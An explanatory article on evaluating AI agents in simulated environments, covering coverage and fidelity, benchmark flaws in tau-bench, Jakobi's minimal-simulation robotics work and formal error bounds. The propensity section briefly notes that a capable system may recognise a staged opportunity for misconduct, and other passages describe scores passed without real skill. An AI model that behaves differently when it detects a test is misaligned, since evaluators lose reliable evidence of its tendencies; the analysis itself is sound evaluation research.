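# Completeness of simulated test environments for evaluating capable AI agents

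## What a simulated test environment includes and leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a database query or a web search, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the job or gives up. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and research, and often test them first in a simulation, such as a mock shop with invented customers or a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for measuring hacking ability. The simulation reproduces some of the tools, people, rules and consequences of the real setting and omits the rest. Whether the tester can still draw correct conclusions about the agent depends on what is missing, what the tester wants to know, and how capable the agent is.

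In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) list cost, safety and privacy as reasons to avoid real settings, and add that nobody can reproduce a real setting exactly. A driving system that learned on public roads, for example, would be slow to train and likely to crash. The researchers also concede that simulations built by hand take a lot of labour and cover a limited range of scenarios.

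### The parts of an environment

A test environment consists of the tools, data, simulated people, rules, task and scoring that an agent meets in a test. Li and colleagues model it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a system whose full state the agent cannot see. The model has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R supplies the score. A set of possible observations Ω and an observation function O determine what the agent sees after each action, and a discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. At an airline's service desk, the state is the booking database and whatever the customer has in mind, the actions are tool calls and messages, and the customer's next message is an observation.

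Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for a single test with defined success criteria, "trial" for one attempt at it, and "grader" for the logic that scores the attempt. It also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a trial, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

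*τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), is a widely used simulated test environment. The database for its airline half holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach this database only through tools, six of which change its contents. A policy document sets the rules on baggage, changes and refunds. GPT-4 plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. After the conversation, a program checks whether the final database is identical to the one correct result and whether the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed. Yao and colleagues simplified the databases, tools and rules because simple parts are easier to keep consistent.

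A simulated airline refund desk is a smaller example. It has six working tools: find a customer, open a booking, check a flight's status, cancel a booking, refund the original card, and issue a travel voucher. A language model plays one customer, and a program checks the final database. The policy also mentions a payments department, and the agent has a mail tool for writing to it because clerks at the real desk have one, but the environment doesn't simulate that department. It also leaves out the passage of time. Under the airline policy in τ-bench, the current time is 15:00 on 15 May 2024 and refunds take 5 to 7 business days, so every refund is due after the test has ended.

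### Coverage and fidelity

The modelled part of an environment is the set of actions and consequences that it reproduces from the real setting. An unmodelled action is one whose real consequences the environment does not reproduce. Coverage is how much of what an agent might do falls within the modelled part, and fidelity is how closely that part behaves like the real setting. In the notation above, coverage concerns which state-action pairs have simulated counterparts to the real P and O, and fidelity concerns how close the simulated P and O are to the real ones on those pairs.

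An environment can be faithful without being broad, and vice versa. Hand-written mock tools tend to be faithful but narrow. *Gecko* (2026), which introduces a simulator for tool calls, describes them as precise on the use cases they were designed for but hard to extend. For example, the cancel tool at the refund desk may follow the airline's rules exactly even though the environment has no payments department. Test-builders can widen coverage piece by piece. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the successor benchmark τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as a caller to technical support does when asked to change a setting.

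A simulated customer will answer anything an agent writes, so hardly any message falls outside the simulation, but it may not answer as a human would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares human and simulated customers across 165 τ-bench tasks and finds that they behave differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated customers unreliable proxies for humans.

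Missing data and faulty tool logic are easy to confuse in practice. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests code-based copies of 14 tools from Lark, an office application, against 50 recorded interactions with the originals. Before each comparison, its researchers had to load the simulator with the exact records that the real call had relied on. Without them, a call could fail because a user's ID was missing from the simulated data, and a tester who saw only the error message would have wrongly blamed the tool's logic.

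### What happens when an agent leaves the modelled part

If a refund at the desk does not go through and the agent decides to contact the payments department, one of four things happens, depending on how the designers built the environment.

1. The agent gets an error, or reaches a dead end. The environment in *ParaAgent* (2026) checks by fixed rules whether a tool exists and whether the request has the right form before it does anything else. A request that fails the check goes no further.
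2. The agent gets an invented reply. In ParaAgent's environment a language model trained on real requests and responses writes the answer to every request that passes the check. Such a model, playing the payments department, might approve the refund and supply a reference number. The simulated customer can invent things too: if the agent asks him to ring his bank, he may well report that he has done so and that the bank agreed.
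3. Nothing follows. The mail tool reports that the message has gone out, and no one reads it.
4. The action affects the real world. *Gecko* notes that some environments simply wrap live services. If the mail tool runs on the airline's actual mail server, a real clerk receives a request about a passenger who does not exist.

An error message can be part of what the environment simulates rather than a sign that something is missing. In τ-bench, for example, the tool returns an error when an agent tries to use a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, because a real booking system would also refuse it.

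Gaps of this kind can raise or lower a score. An error where the real payments department would have helped makes the agent look worse than it is, while an invented approval makes it look better. Scoring is also part of the environment and can have gaps too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a τ²-bench flight-booking task and used it to get the customer a better result than the expected one, but the evaluation as written counted this as a failure.

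The upward error in τ-bench is larger. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a trivial agent that returns empty responses on the airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, against 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returns nothing therefore leaves the same database as one that explains the rule. At a real airline, a customer who got no answer would call again or dispute the charge, but the test ends before any of that.

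Taking scores at face value can seriously distort comparisons between agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models from that year on the 50 airline tasks with the same set-up. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. A program that never responds would rank above GPT-5 on these tasks.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had tasks an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or fail despite having it, and that seven had graders whose results did not match real success. They estimated that these flaws can overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Some of the errors come from ordinary bugs in grading code rather than from missing parts of the environment, and these bugs would spoil a test even in a perfect replica.

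The unmodelled-action rate, p, is the share of an agent's runs that contain at least one unmodelled action. It limits how far those actions can have distorted the measured success rate. Suppose the refund desk runs 100 trials and the grader passes 70. Ten trials contain an unmodelled action, and four of those ten passed. If the grader was right about the other 90, those include 66 successes, and the ten doubtful trials could add between zero and ten more. The true success rate is therefore between 66% and 76%, a range as wide as p. However, p only reflects actions the agent tried in the test, so it misses actions the agent had no tool for, such as sending mail.

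### Valid for which purpose

Every simulation omits something, so completeness cannot be the standard. People who build simulations of factories, forests and weapons have for decades judged a model by whether it is accurate enough for its purpose. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) defines validation as showing that a model has, within its domain of applicability, "a satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application". The wording dates from 1979, as an earlier tutorial by Sargent acknowledges. On this view, if a model has to answer several questions, its users must establish its validity for each one separately, and they should set the required accuracy before they build it. Sargent also recommends the simplest model that meets the purpose.

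The simulated refund desk may be entirely adequate for testing whether an agent applies the rule that a customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking, since that requires only a booking, a clock reading and two or three tools. It is no use for estimating how many disputed refunds the agent would settle in a month. Even success under many sets of conditions does not guarantee that a simulation is valid throughout its domain, because being too inaccurate under one set makes it invalid.

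Bernard Zeigler, a founder of the theory of simulation, formalized the purpose in the 1970s as the experimental frame, a specification of the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments with it. Zeigler (2026), in *Experimental Frame–System Under Test (EFSUT)*, illustrates it with a forest. To study how lightning starts fires, a modeller might record lightning, rain, wind and smoke and ignore everything else. A finer frame adds the moisture of the vegetation and the amount of unburned material. For each frame, the modeller uses the simplest model that can answer the questions under study. No one can have a model that is valid in every frame. *Modeling Simulation Concepts* (2021), a set of course notes on Zeigler's theory, calls such a model the base model and treats it as purely hypothetical.

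*Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023) lists three working components of a frame: a generator that supplies the inputs, a transducer that analyses the outputs, and an acceptor that decides whether the conditions of the experiment hold. The refund desk has a generator (the task and the simulated customer) and a transducer (the database check), but no acceptor. If a run comes to involve a payments department that the environment doesn't include, nothing detects the problem, and the grader scores the run like any other. Zhu and colleagues recommend a narrow version of an acceptor, which would stop the evaluation if it detected that an outside service had failed during a test.

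The acceptor, which checks whether a run stayed within the conditions for which the simulation is valid, matters more in an agent test than in a forest fire model. The experimenter decides when lightning strikes in the fire model, but an agent supplies many of the inputs to its own test, and the tester learns only afterwards whether they stayed within those conditions.

### Can, cannot and would not

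A test result can support the claim that an agent can do something, that it cannot, or that it would not. The simulated refund desk supports some of these claims better than others.

Showing that an agent can do a task requires the least complete simulation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that completing a task conclusively shows the capability and so sets a lower bound on what the system can do. This is slightly too strong for a partial simulation, where the bound holds only if the simulation modelled every step the success depended on. In a simulated airline, for example, a refund that went through on an invented approval is not evidence that the agent can issue refunds. But the tester only has to check the steps the agent actually took, so the rest of the airline doesn't need to be simulated.

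*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, so a single success is not enough to show one. In τ-bench, the GPT-4o agent passed over 60% of retail tasks on average, but its chance of passing the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%. Showing reliability takes more trials, but it does not require a larger simulated world as long as the agent stays within the modelled part.

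A claim that an agent cannot do something covers every route to doing it, including those the tester never thought of. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish such a claim under present methods. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases of one common type on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. Other researchers then gave the same model different tools and a different way of working, and it succeeded in 71% of those cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several attempts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls the point a commonplace and adds that the strength of a claim of inability depends on how much effort went into eliciting the ability. An incomplete test environment limits that effort. If the only way to rescue a stuck refund runs through the payments department, and the environment leaves that department out, an agent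 that would have found the solution fails along with one that would not. Anthropic similarly advises test-builders that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

The claim that an agent "would not" do something concerns its propensity, the tendency to use an ability it has. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that testers need to measure propensity separately, since a system with excellent communication skills but little inclination to manipulate will do worse at persuasion than its skills suggest. To show that an agent would refrain from an action, the test environment must make the action possible and resemble the circumstances in which the agent will work, including the people involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an organisation whose agent will deal with other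 organisations' agents may have to test propensity on simulated counterparties that do not behave like the real ones. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a staged opportunity for misconduct can expose a bad tendency, but that good behaviour in one is never robust evidence of a good tendency, partly because a capable system may recognise that the opportunity is staged.

A tester might want to know whether the agent at the refund desk would give one customer's travel plans to another person who asks for them. The simulated customer never asks about anyone else, and no stranger can write in, so even a thousand clean runs would provide no evidence about this. The tester would have to add a second person with a plausible reason for asking, and make it look to the agent as if disclosing the plans would have the same effect as at a real airline.

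## Minimal simulations: how an incomplete simulator can be enough

Sargent's advice to build the simplest model that meets the purpose doesn't specify how simple that model can be. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, worked out an answer for robots. Researchers in his field, evolutionary robotics, breed controllers, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. A computer generates a population of controllers, usually small neural networks, and gives each one a score, called its fitness, for how well it does a task. It then fills the next generation with recombined and slightly altered copies of those that scored higher. One run of evolution can require hundreds of thousands of scores.

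Evolving controllers on real robots takes too long. In one experiment that Jakobi (1997) cites, a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve collision-free movement, at 39 minutes per generation. Simulation runs faster, but Mataric and Cliff had argued in 1996 that as robots became more complicated, a simulation accurate enough to trust would take more time than it saved. Jakobi replied in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that designers didn't need that accuracy. If they randomly vary the right parts of the simulation, Jakobi argued, "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" it is, and controllers that reliably do well in it will still work on the real robot.

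### Base set and implementation aspects

Every simulation has limited coverage and imperfect fidelity, and either can cause a reality gap, a difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in reality. Jakobi counts a controller as having crossed the gap if it reliably does its task on the real robot, even if its movements and score differ from those in simulation.

Jakobi deals with missing features by starting from what the controller uses. A robot whose only sensors are sonar cannot react to the colour of a wall, so the simulated colour can be wrong. The base set is the set of real interactions between robot and surroundings that the designer decides to reproduce, such as the way an infrared sensor responds to a nearby object. The program still needs values for everything else in order to run, and these values, which the designer chooses arbitrarily, are the implementation aspects.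 A controller is "base set exclusive" if its behaviour depends only on the modelled base set. If the model of the base set were perfect, nothing such a controller depends on would differ between the simulation and the world.

No such model is perfect, so Jakobi's second condition is that the controller must be "base set robust", meaning it still works despite the differences between the modelled interactions and the real ones. Controllers that constantly correct their course using feedback tend to have this property, and many tasks allow some error anyway. The two conditions together are sufficient for a successful transfer.

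In an agent's test environment, the base set is the part that is modelled. If the environment doesn't simulate a payments department but invents an approval from it, that approval is an implementation aspect. Gaps in coverage are harmless if the agent's behaviour depends only on the base set (exclusivity), and imperfect fidelity is harmless if that behaviour tolerates differences between the modelled part and reality (robustness).

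Jakobi's method for producing controllers with both properties has three steps.

1. Identify a base set large enough to support the behaviour, and build a simulation that includes a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so much that a controller relying on any of them cannot score well consistently.
3. Vary every modelled interaction from trial to trial as well, by roughly the amount the model may be wrong, but not so much that no good controller evolves.

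Each controller's fitness score is an average over several trials. A controller that steers by a feature that changes from trial to trial will do well in some and badly in others, so over many generations it loses out to one that uses only features that stay the same.

Jakobi's claims for this approach became more cautious. The March 1997 preprint, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, says that controllers that are reliably fit in such a simulation are "guaranteed to cross the reality gap". In the published paper, he calls the steps general guidelines that cannot guarantee success every time. In *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998) wrote that such controllers "will almost certainly transfer".

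### Noise that a controller can rely on

The insistence on variation between trials goes back to an earlier experiment. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) built a detailed simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, from measurements of the real machine. They evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. The simulation had either no noise, the noise they had measured on the robot, or double that amount. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, 30 runs in all, then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

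| Noise in the simulation | Average match, obstacle avoidance | Average match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each average covers only five runs, but the causes of two failures are clear. In simulation, one controller from the noiseless simulator always turned exactly ninety degrees, so it circled the room forever without touching anything. The real robot's turns were never exact, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot ran into things.

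The other failure came from too much noise. A light-seeking controller that had done well in the double-noise simulation scored 2 out of 10 for its match with reality, the lowest mark in the study. It used one light sensor on each side to drive the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors received little light, and the two signals were never strong enough at the same time to drive it forward. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. In the simulation, the extra noise had regularly raised both signals above the threshold, and the controller had evolved to depend on it.

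*Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, a 2007 review, describes an earlier finding by Grefenstette and colleagues that too much noise is better than too little because it encourages more general solutions. The light-seeker is a counterexample. Jakobi's 1997 paper explains that the extra noise changed from moment to moment but had the same level in every trial, so the controller could rely on it. If the designer picks a new random noise level before each trial, a controller that needs the noise fails in the quiet trials. Ordinary sensor noise stays in the simulation because real sensors have it, and Jakobi treats it as part of the base set.

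A tester can easily make the same mistake with an agent. If the simulated payments department words its approval differently in every message, the replies look varied, but the department still always approves. The tester would have to vary the decision itself from run to run.

### Two corridors in place of a maze

Jakobi first tried the full method on a memory task. A Khepera drives down a corridor and passes a light that shines from the left or the right. When it reaches the T-junction at the end, it can no longer see the light, but it has to turn towards the side the light came from.

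The simulation has two separate straight corridors instead of a T-junction. In the first phase the virtual robot drives along one of them. After a set distance the program moves it to the middle of the other and rotates it by 90 degrees, so that it faces a wall with open space to its left and right. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, and at that range a T-maze looks like an endless corridor almost everywhere. The main difference is behind the robot at the junction, where a real maze has the opening it just came through and the simulation has an unbroken wall. Jakobi therefore treated the sensor readings from that stretch of wall, and from about 5 cm on either side of it, as an implementation aspect. The sensors returned their maximum value there in some trials, low values in others, and random values in others, so a controller that reacted to the wall behind it could not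 do well consistently.

The base set consists of how the robot moves in response to its motors, how its infrared sensors respond to straight walls, and how its light sensors respond to a bright light. A look-up table of 72 values gives the robot's horizontal and vertical movement for 36 headings. Another, of 80 values, gives wall distances for eight sensors at ten orientations. The whole program is about 300 lines of code. It ignores momentum, and Jakobi chose one constant in the distance formula fairly arbitrarily, without measuring it accurately.

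At the start of each trial the program drew new values for the following features, among others.

| Feature | Range | Role in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the light | left or right | implementation aspect |
| Corridor width | 13 to 23 cm | implementation aspect |
| Starting direction | up to 22.5 degrees off straight ahead | implementation aspect |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm | implementation aspect |
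| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | implementation aspect |
| Scaled distance beyond which an infrared sensor reads zero | 7.1 to 10.1 | base set |
| Scaled distance below which it reads its maximum | 4.1 to 6.1 | base set |

Each fitness score was the average of ten trials, each lasting 15 simulated seconds. The program scored each new controller and rescored both its parents, so a generation of 100 new controllers took 300 evaluations. Good controllers appeared within about 1,000 generations, or 300 × 15 × 10 × 1,000 = 45 million seconds (about 17 months) of simulated time. (The paper prints the last factor as 100, which would give a tenth of that total.) A workstation of the period completed the run in about four hours.

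Jakobi then loaded one typical network onto a real Khepera and ran 60 trials in a row, 20 in each of three corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot completed the task in all 60, even though the narrowest corridor was outside the range the simulation had covered. This is strong evidence that the network transferred, but it doesn't show that the network never fails. A controller that fails once in 20 attempts on average would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row.

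### The gantry robot and the walking robot

The second experiment used vision. The gantry robot at Sussex is a camera on a motorised frame that moves like a small wheeled robot. Its task was to head for a white triangle on a black wall rather than the white square beside it. An earlier team had evolved controllers for this task on the real machine in about 36 hours. Those controllers were roughly 80% reliable under controlled lighting, failed if someone opened the blinds, and failed completely under lamps flashing at different frequencies.

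Jakobi wanted controllers that worked under the flashing lamps, but he didn't simulate how the lamps lit the arena. On the camera's brightness scale of 0 to 15, his simulation specified only that a point on the black wall reads between 0 and 13 and a point on a white shape between 14 and 15. How the values varied within those limits was an implementation aspect, and the program switched between three schemes from trial to trial. Points on the floor and ceiling could take any value, so controllers learned to ignore them. The run simulated more than three years of robot time in about 12 hours. Under the flashing lamps, the real robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when it was on the right and 97 of 100 when it was on the left. Jakobi was blocking the light with his body during one of the five failures.

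Jakobi (1998), in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, simplified further with an eight-legged robot about 30 cm long. Sixteen motors move its legs. It is very hard to model what happens when the legs collide or the belly drags on the floor, but a robot that walks well avoids both, so Jakobi modelled only good walking. The simulation is very inaccurate for any other movement, and the fitness score penalises instability and dragging so that controllers don't benefit from them. He added no random variation because the modelled walking was already close enough to real walking and the sensor model was too simple to contain false details that controllers could depend on. Evolution took about 14 hours to run and covered more than 11 weeks of simulated time.

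Jakobi reports that the real robot walked, turned away from obstacles and backed off when it hit something. He gives no measurements, partly because the legs had no position sensors, so this is weaker evidence than the counted trials with the other two robots. He also notes that the shortcut is useless when the designer can't tell in advance what successful behaviour will involve. This is common with AI agents, because a customer's problem may have several good solutions and the test-builder may not have thought of them all.

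### What the designer has to know

According to Jakobi, the hardest part of step two is finding the implementation aspects. Many are accidental by-products of the modelling. Suppose a real sensor pointed at a dark wall returns values between 0 and 13, and the designer makes the simulated sensor return 7 every time. The model looks correct because 7 is in the right range, but a controller could evolve to depend on that exact value. If the designer overlooks such a feature, it stays constant in every trial, and a controller can exploit it and still be perfectly reliable in simulation. In τ-bench, for example, the date never changes, and a designer could easily forget that this is a feature of the simulation.

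The opposite danger is a base set that is too small. Jakobi warns that designers who simplify too eagerly may leave out so much of the world that no successful behaviour is possible. Even a sufficient base set has a drawback. Evolution on a real robot can use anything in the surroundings, including things no designer has thought of, and a minimal simulation rules that out. Jakobi also sees an advantage in this. He repeats a well-known story about a military neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to distinguish morning photographs from afternoon ones. He says such a network could not evolve in a minimal simulation, though this is true only if the designer has thought of varying the light.

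Randomness also makes the task harder. On the gantry robot, Jakobi first reused the earlier team's type of controller, but repeated runs produced nothing reliable, and he had to switch to a different type.

On whether the method scales, he argues that the resources a minimal simulation needs depend on the complexity of the base set. The T-maze program could handle a long maze with many junctions and a series of lights to remember with little added code, because the robot's sensors would still detect only straight walls and lights. In 1997 he thought it too early to say whether future robots would need more complex interactions with their surroundings. An agent at a refund desk certainly does, because its work depends on what customers write, which no small table can supply.

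### Domain randomisation

Modern robotics uses a closely related method called domain randomisation. Developers train a neural network in many versions of a simulation, with different textures, lighting, masses, friction, delays and sensor noise, so that it will also work in the real world. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) emphasises that its version needs no further training on real data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey, describes domain randomisation as one of the most common approaches to the reality gap and says it can reduce every kind of gap. The survey also lists alternatives, including methods that adapt the simulation's parameters during training.

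*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces domain randomization to Jakobi's 1997 paper and repeats his distinction between features to randomise completely and features to randomise slightly. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) calls the 1995 experiments arguably the first transfer from simulation to reality in robotics, and says that recent methods differ from early ones mainly in changing the simulator's parameters directly. That difference applies better to the 1995 experiments, which added noise to sensors and motors, than to the T-maze experiment, where the program redrew the sensor model's constants at every trial.

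Later papers describe the method as harder to use than Jakobi did. Sixteen years after his paper, *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) still described the gap as arguably one of the main obstacles to wider use of evolution in robotics, because solutions found in simulation often could not be used on the real machine. According to *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019), success depends heavily on choosing the right ranges for the randomised values, and most successful projects chose them using real-world data, whereas Jakobi had relied on the designer's own sense of how inaccurate the model was. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found that drawing values evenly from the whole range can produce mediocre and inconsistent results, and that robots generalised better when training concentrated on the most informative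 variations.

### Selecting in a simulator and testing in one

In all this work, the simulator helps produce the controller. Evolution discards controllers that depend on unreliable features, and training in randomised simulations adjusts a network until it no longer depends on them. An AI agent has usually finished training before it is tested, so randomising a feature of the test environment may change its score but won't remove any dependence on that feature.

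In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb over a wall. He added random noise to their neural networks during evolution, during the final evaluation, during both or during neither. Noise during evolution alone gave the best results, and noise during evaluation alone gave the worst. He then varied the friction of the floor in the final evaluation. Controllers that had evolved without noise did worse than before, while those that had evolved with it showed no significant change. Varying the friction revealed which controllers depended on a constant floor but did not improve them. Stanton ran the whole experiment in simulation, so it did not directly test transfer to a real robot.

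A tester at the refund desk could use randomisation in the same way, as a diagnostic. Suppose a refund gets stuck, and the simulated payments department approves it in ten runs, refuses it in ten and never answers in ten. The agent writes to the department every time, but passes only the ten runs with an approval. This tells the tester that the agent's success depends on a reply the environment made up. The overall score of 33% means little, because it mostly reflects how often the tester had the department approve. If the department had approved in half the runs, the same agent would have scored 50%.

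If the agent had passed all 30 runs, the tester could have drawn a conclusion like Jakobi's, that the agent's success did not depend on the department's reply. This inference works for a finished agent as well as for an evolving population. In both cases it holds only if the different versions share nothing that the agent could be using.

Wrongly failing an agent matters more in a test than in evolution. When a minimal simulation rejects a controller that would have worked on the real robot, another controller takes its place and the designer loses only some computing time. The gantry simulation, for example, rejects any controller that steers by the floor, even though a real floor might have been a good guide. But a tester has only one agent to assess. If the real payments department would have released the money, the 20 failures are wrong, and more randomisation won't correct them. The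 tester has to either model the department properly or set those runs aside and accept a less certain score.

Jakobi's standard of success also suits a designer better than a tester. He asks only whether the finished controller works on the real robot, so it does not matter if its fitness in simulation was too high or too low. A tester wants to use the score, and needs evidence that scores in the simulation correlate with performance outside it.

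A developer who trains an agent in the simulated refund desk by rewarding successful runs is in the same position as Jakobi. Randomising the payments department's reply would discourage the agent from relying on an approval, but it might also teach the agent never to contact the department, which could be wrong for the real job. This problem arises when the base set is too small, and the remedy is again to model the department.

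Even for selection, Jakobi's argument depends on how good the search is at finding things to exploit. He concedes that it may be very hard to ensure that the different versions of a feature have nothing in common, but claims that evolution will find it far easier to ignore an unreliable feature than to discover a reliable way of using it. This is plausible for the T-maze, where the networks had ten neurons. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, give a reason to doubt that it holds for every system. They derive bounds on how far a policy trained with domain randomisation can fall short of the best real-world policy, and their theory highlights the importance of memory. A system that remembers what has happened so far in a trial can work out which version of the simulation it is in and adapt to it. An agent at the refund desk could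 query the payments department, see how it responds, and only then decide whether to rely on it.

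## Why a more capable agent needs a more complete simulation

A controller that meets both of Jakobi's conditions loses no performance when it moves from the simulation to the real robot, but few agents will meet them in full. At the refund desk, an agent may help most customers with the six working tools and write to the payments department only when a refund gets stuck. The tester then needs to know how much those few runs could have changed the score. A short calculation gives an upper limit, which depends on how often the agent being tested does something the environment doesn't model. An environment that is complete enough for one agent can therefore be far too incomplete for another.

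### How wrong the score can be

Suppose the simulated desk and the real one behave identically until the agent's first unmodelled action. Up to that point, each tool returns the same replies with the same probabilities at both desks, and the customers write the same messages. Afterwards the desks may differ in any way whatever. Let p be the unmodelled-action rate, and let Δ be the largest possible difference between two scores for one run, which is 1 on a pass-or-fail test. Then

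|expected simulated score − expected real score| ≤ p × Δ.

To see why, suppose the agent works at both desks with the same customer, the same random choices inside the agent, and the same random draws behind every reply. While it stays in the modelled part, it reads the same messages at both desks and so takes the same actions. If it stays there to the end, it scores the same at both. Scores can differ only in runs with an unmodelled action, which make up a share p of the total, and each such run can add a difference of at most Δ.

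The paired runs also reach the first unmodelled action at the same point, because nothing differs between them before it. The share of runs that contain an unmodelled action is therefore the same at both desks, so the tester can measure p in the simulator alone, subject only to sampling error.

Cryptographers use the same argument. In *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, Bellare and Rogaway treat an attack on a cipher as an exchange between an attacker and a program, called a game, that answers the attacker's queries. Two games are "identical-until-bad" if their code differs only in what happens after a flag called *bad* becomes true. The method's fundamental lemma is that the probability of a given output differs between two such games by at most the probability that a run sets the flag, which is the same in both games. In an agent test,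 the agent sets the flag when it first takes an action that the simulation doesn't model.

The same paper shows how a guarantee of this kind depends on the strength of the opponent. With the key and block sizes of DES, an old standard cipher, an attacker needs about 2⁵⁵ queries to tell single encryption from a random scrambling of the data with an advantage of one half, and more than 2⁷⁸ queries for triple encryption. A cryptographer has to allow for every attacker up to a stated number of queries, while a tester needs only the p of the agent under test but must measure it again for each new agent.

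Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, includes results closely related to the bound. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017), a policy's value in the full environment is at least its value in a reduced model of the known states, minus the probability of escaping to an unknown state. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) points out that such a guarantee need only hold for the policy being evaluated, provided that policy is unlikely to leave the known part of the environment.

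Suppose two agents are tested in the same simulated refund desk. The weaker one passes 70% of its runs and has a p of 2%, so its expected success rate at a real desk is between 68% and 72%. The stronger one passes 80% but has a p of 30%, because it looks for a workaround whenever a refund gets stuck. Its expected success rate at a real desk could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The stronger agent scores ten points higher in the test, but it could do 22 points worse than the weaker one at a real airline.

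Counting how many doubtful runs passed narrows this range to a width of p, as in the earlier example of 100 trials. If half of the stronger agent's doubtful runs passed, its real figure is between 65% and 95%. The error reaches the full p × Δ only if every doubtful run passes in the simulator and would fail at the real desk, or the reverse.

Δ matters as much as p when the score measures harm. Suppose the tester scores each run by what it costs the airline, and a wrong payment could cost up to $10,000. A p of 2% then allows an error of $200 per run, which may well exceed the average cost the test recorded. The possible error is unlimited if a single run could do unlimited harm. If the airline caps what the agent can pay out at the real desk, and the simulation has the same cap, Δ falls and the simulation becomes more informative without any other change to it.

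The bound holds only if the two desks are identical at the start. It doesn't cover a tool that only the real desk has, such as a telephone, because the agent's behaviour can then differ from the first moment. The bound also holds only if the tester recognises every unmodelled action and the grader is right about all the other runs.

### When the modelled part is inexact

A simulated customer never behaves exactly like a real one, so the bound needs a second term. Let ε be the largest gap, at any step within the modelled part, between the simulated and the real probability of any set of replies. Statisticians call this gap the total variation distance. If it is at most ε, it is possible to pair the two desks so that they give different replies at that step with a probability of no more than ε. Over a run of T steps, the chance that they have given a different reply somewhere is at most T ×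 ε. The scores can then differ only if the simulated run contains an unmodelled action or the replies have diverged, so the limit becomes

Δ × (p + Tε).

With 20 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the new term adds two percentage points. The weaker agent's real success is then between 66% and 74%, and the stronger agent's between 48% and 100%. If ε is 1%, the new term adds 20 points for both. Fidelity is then a much bigger problem than coverage for the weaker agent, and improving the simulated customer would help more than adding a payments department.

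Capable agents are also harder to test because their runs can be longer. If a developer gives an agent a 200-step job, an ε of 0.1% allows up to 20 percentage points of error, even if the agent never leaves the modelled part of the environment.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call results of this type simulation lemmas. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves one by first bounding the difference in value by the distance between the probabilities of whole runs, then breaking that distance down into errors at each step. In the version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), which credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh, the error is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. Under that version, a badly simulated part of the airline adds nothing to the error if the agent never goes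 there. A simulator's fidelity figure therefore depends on the agent being tested, because a new agent may spend its time in other parts.

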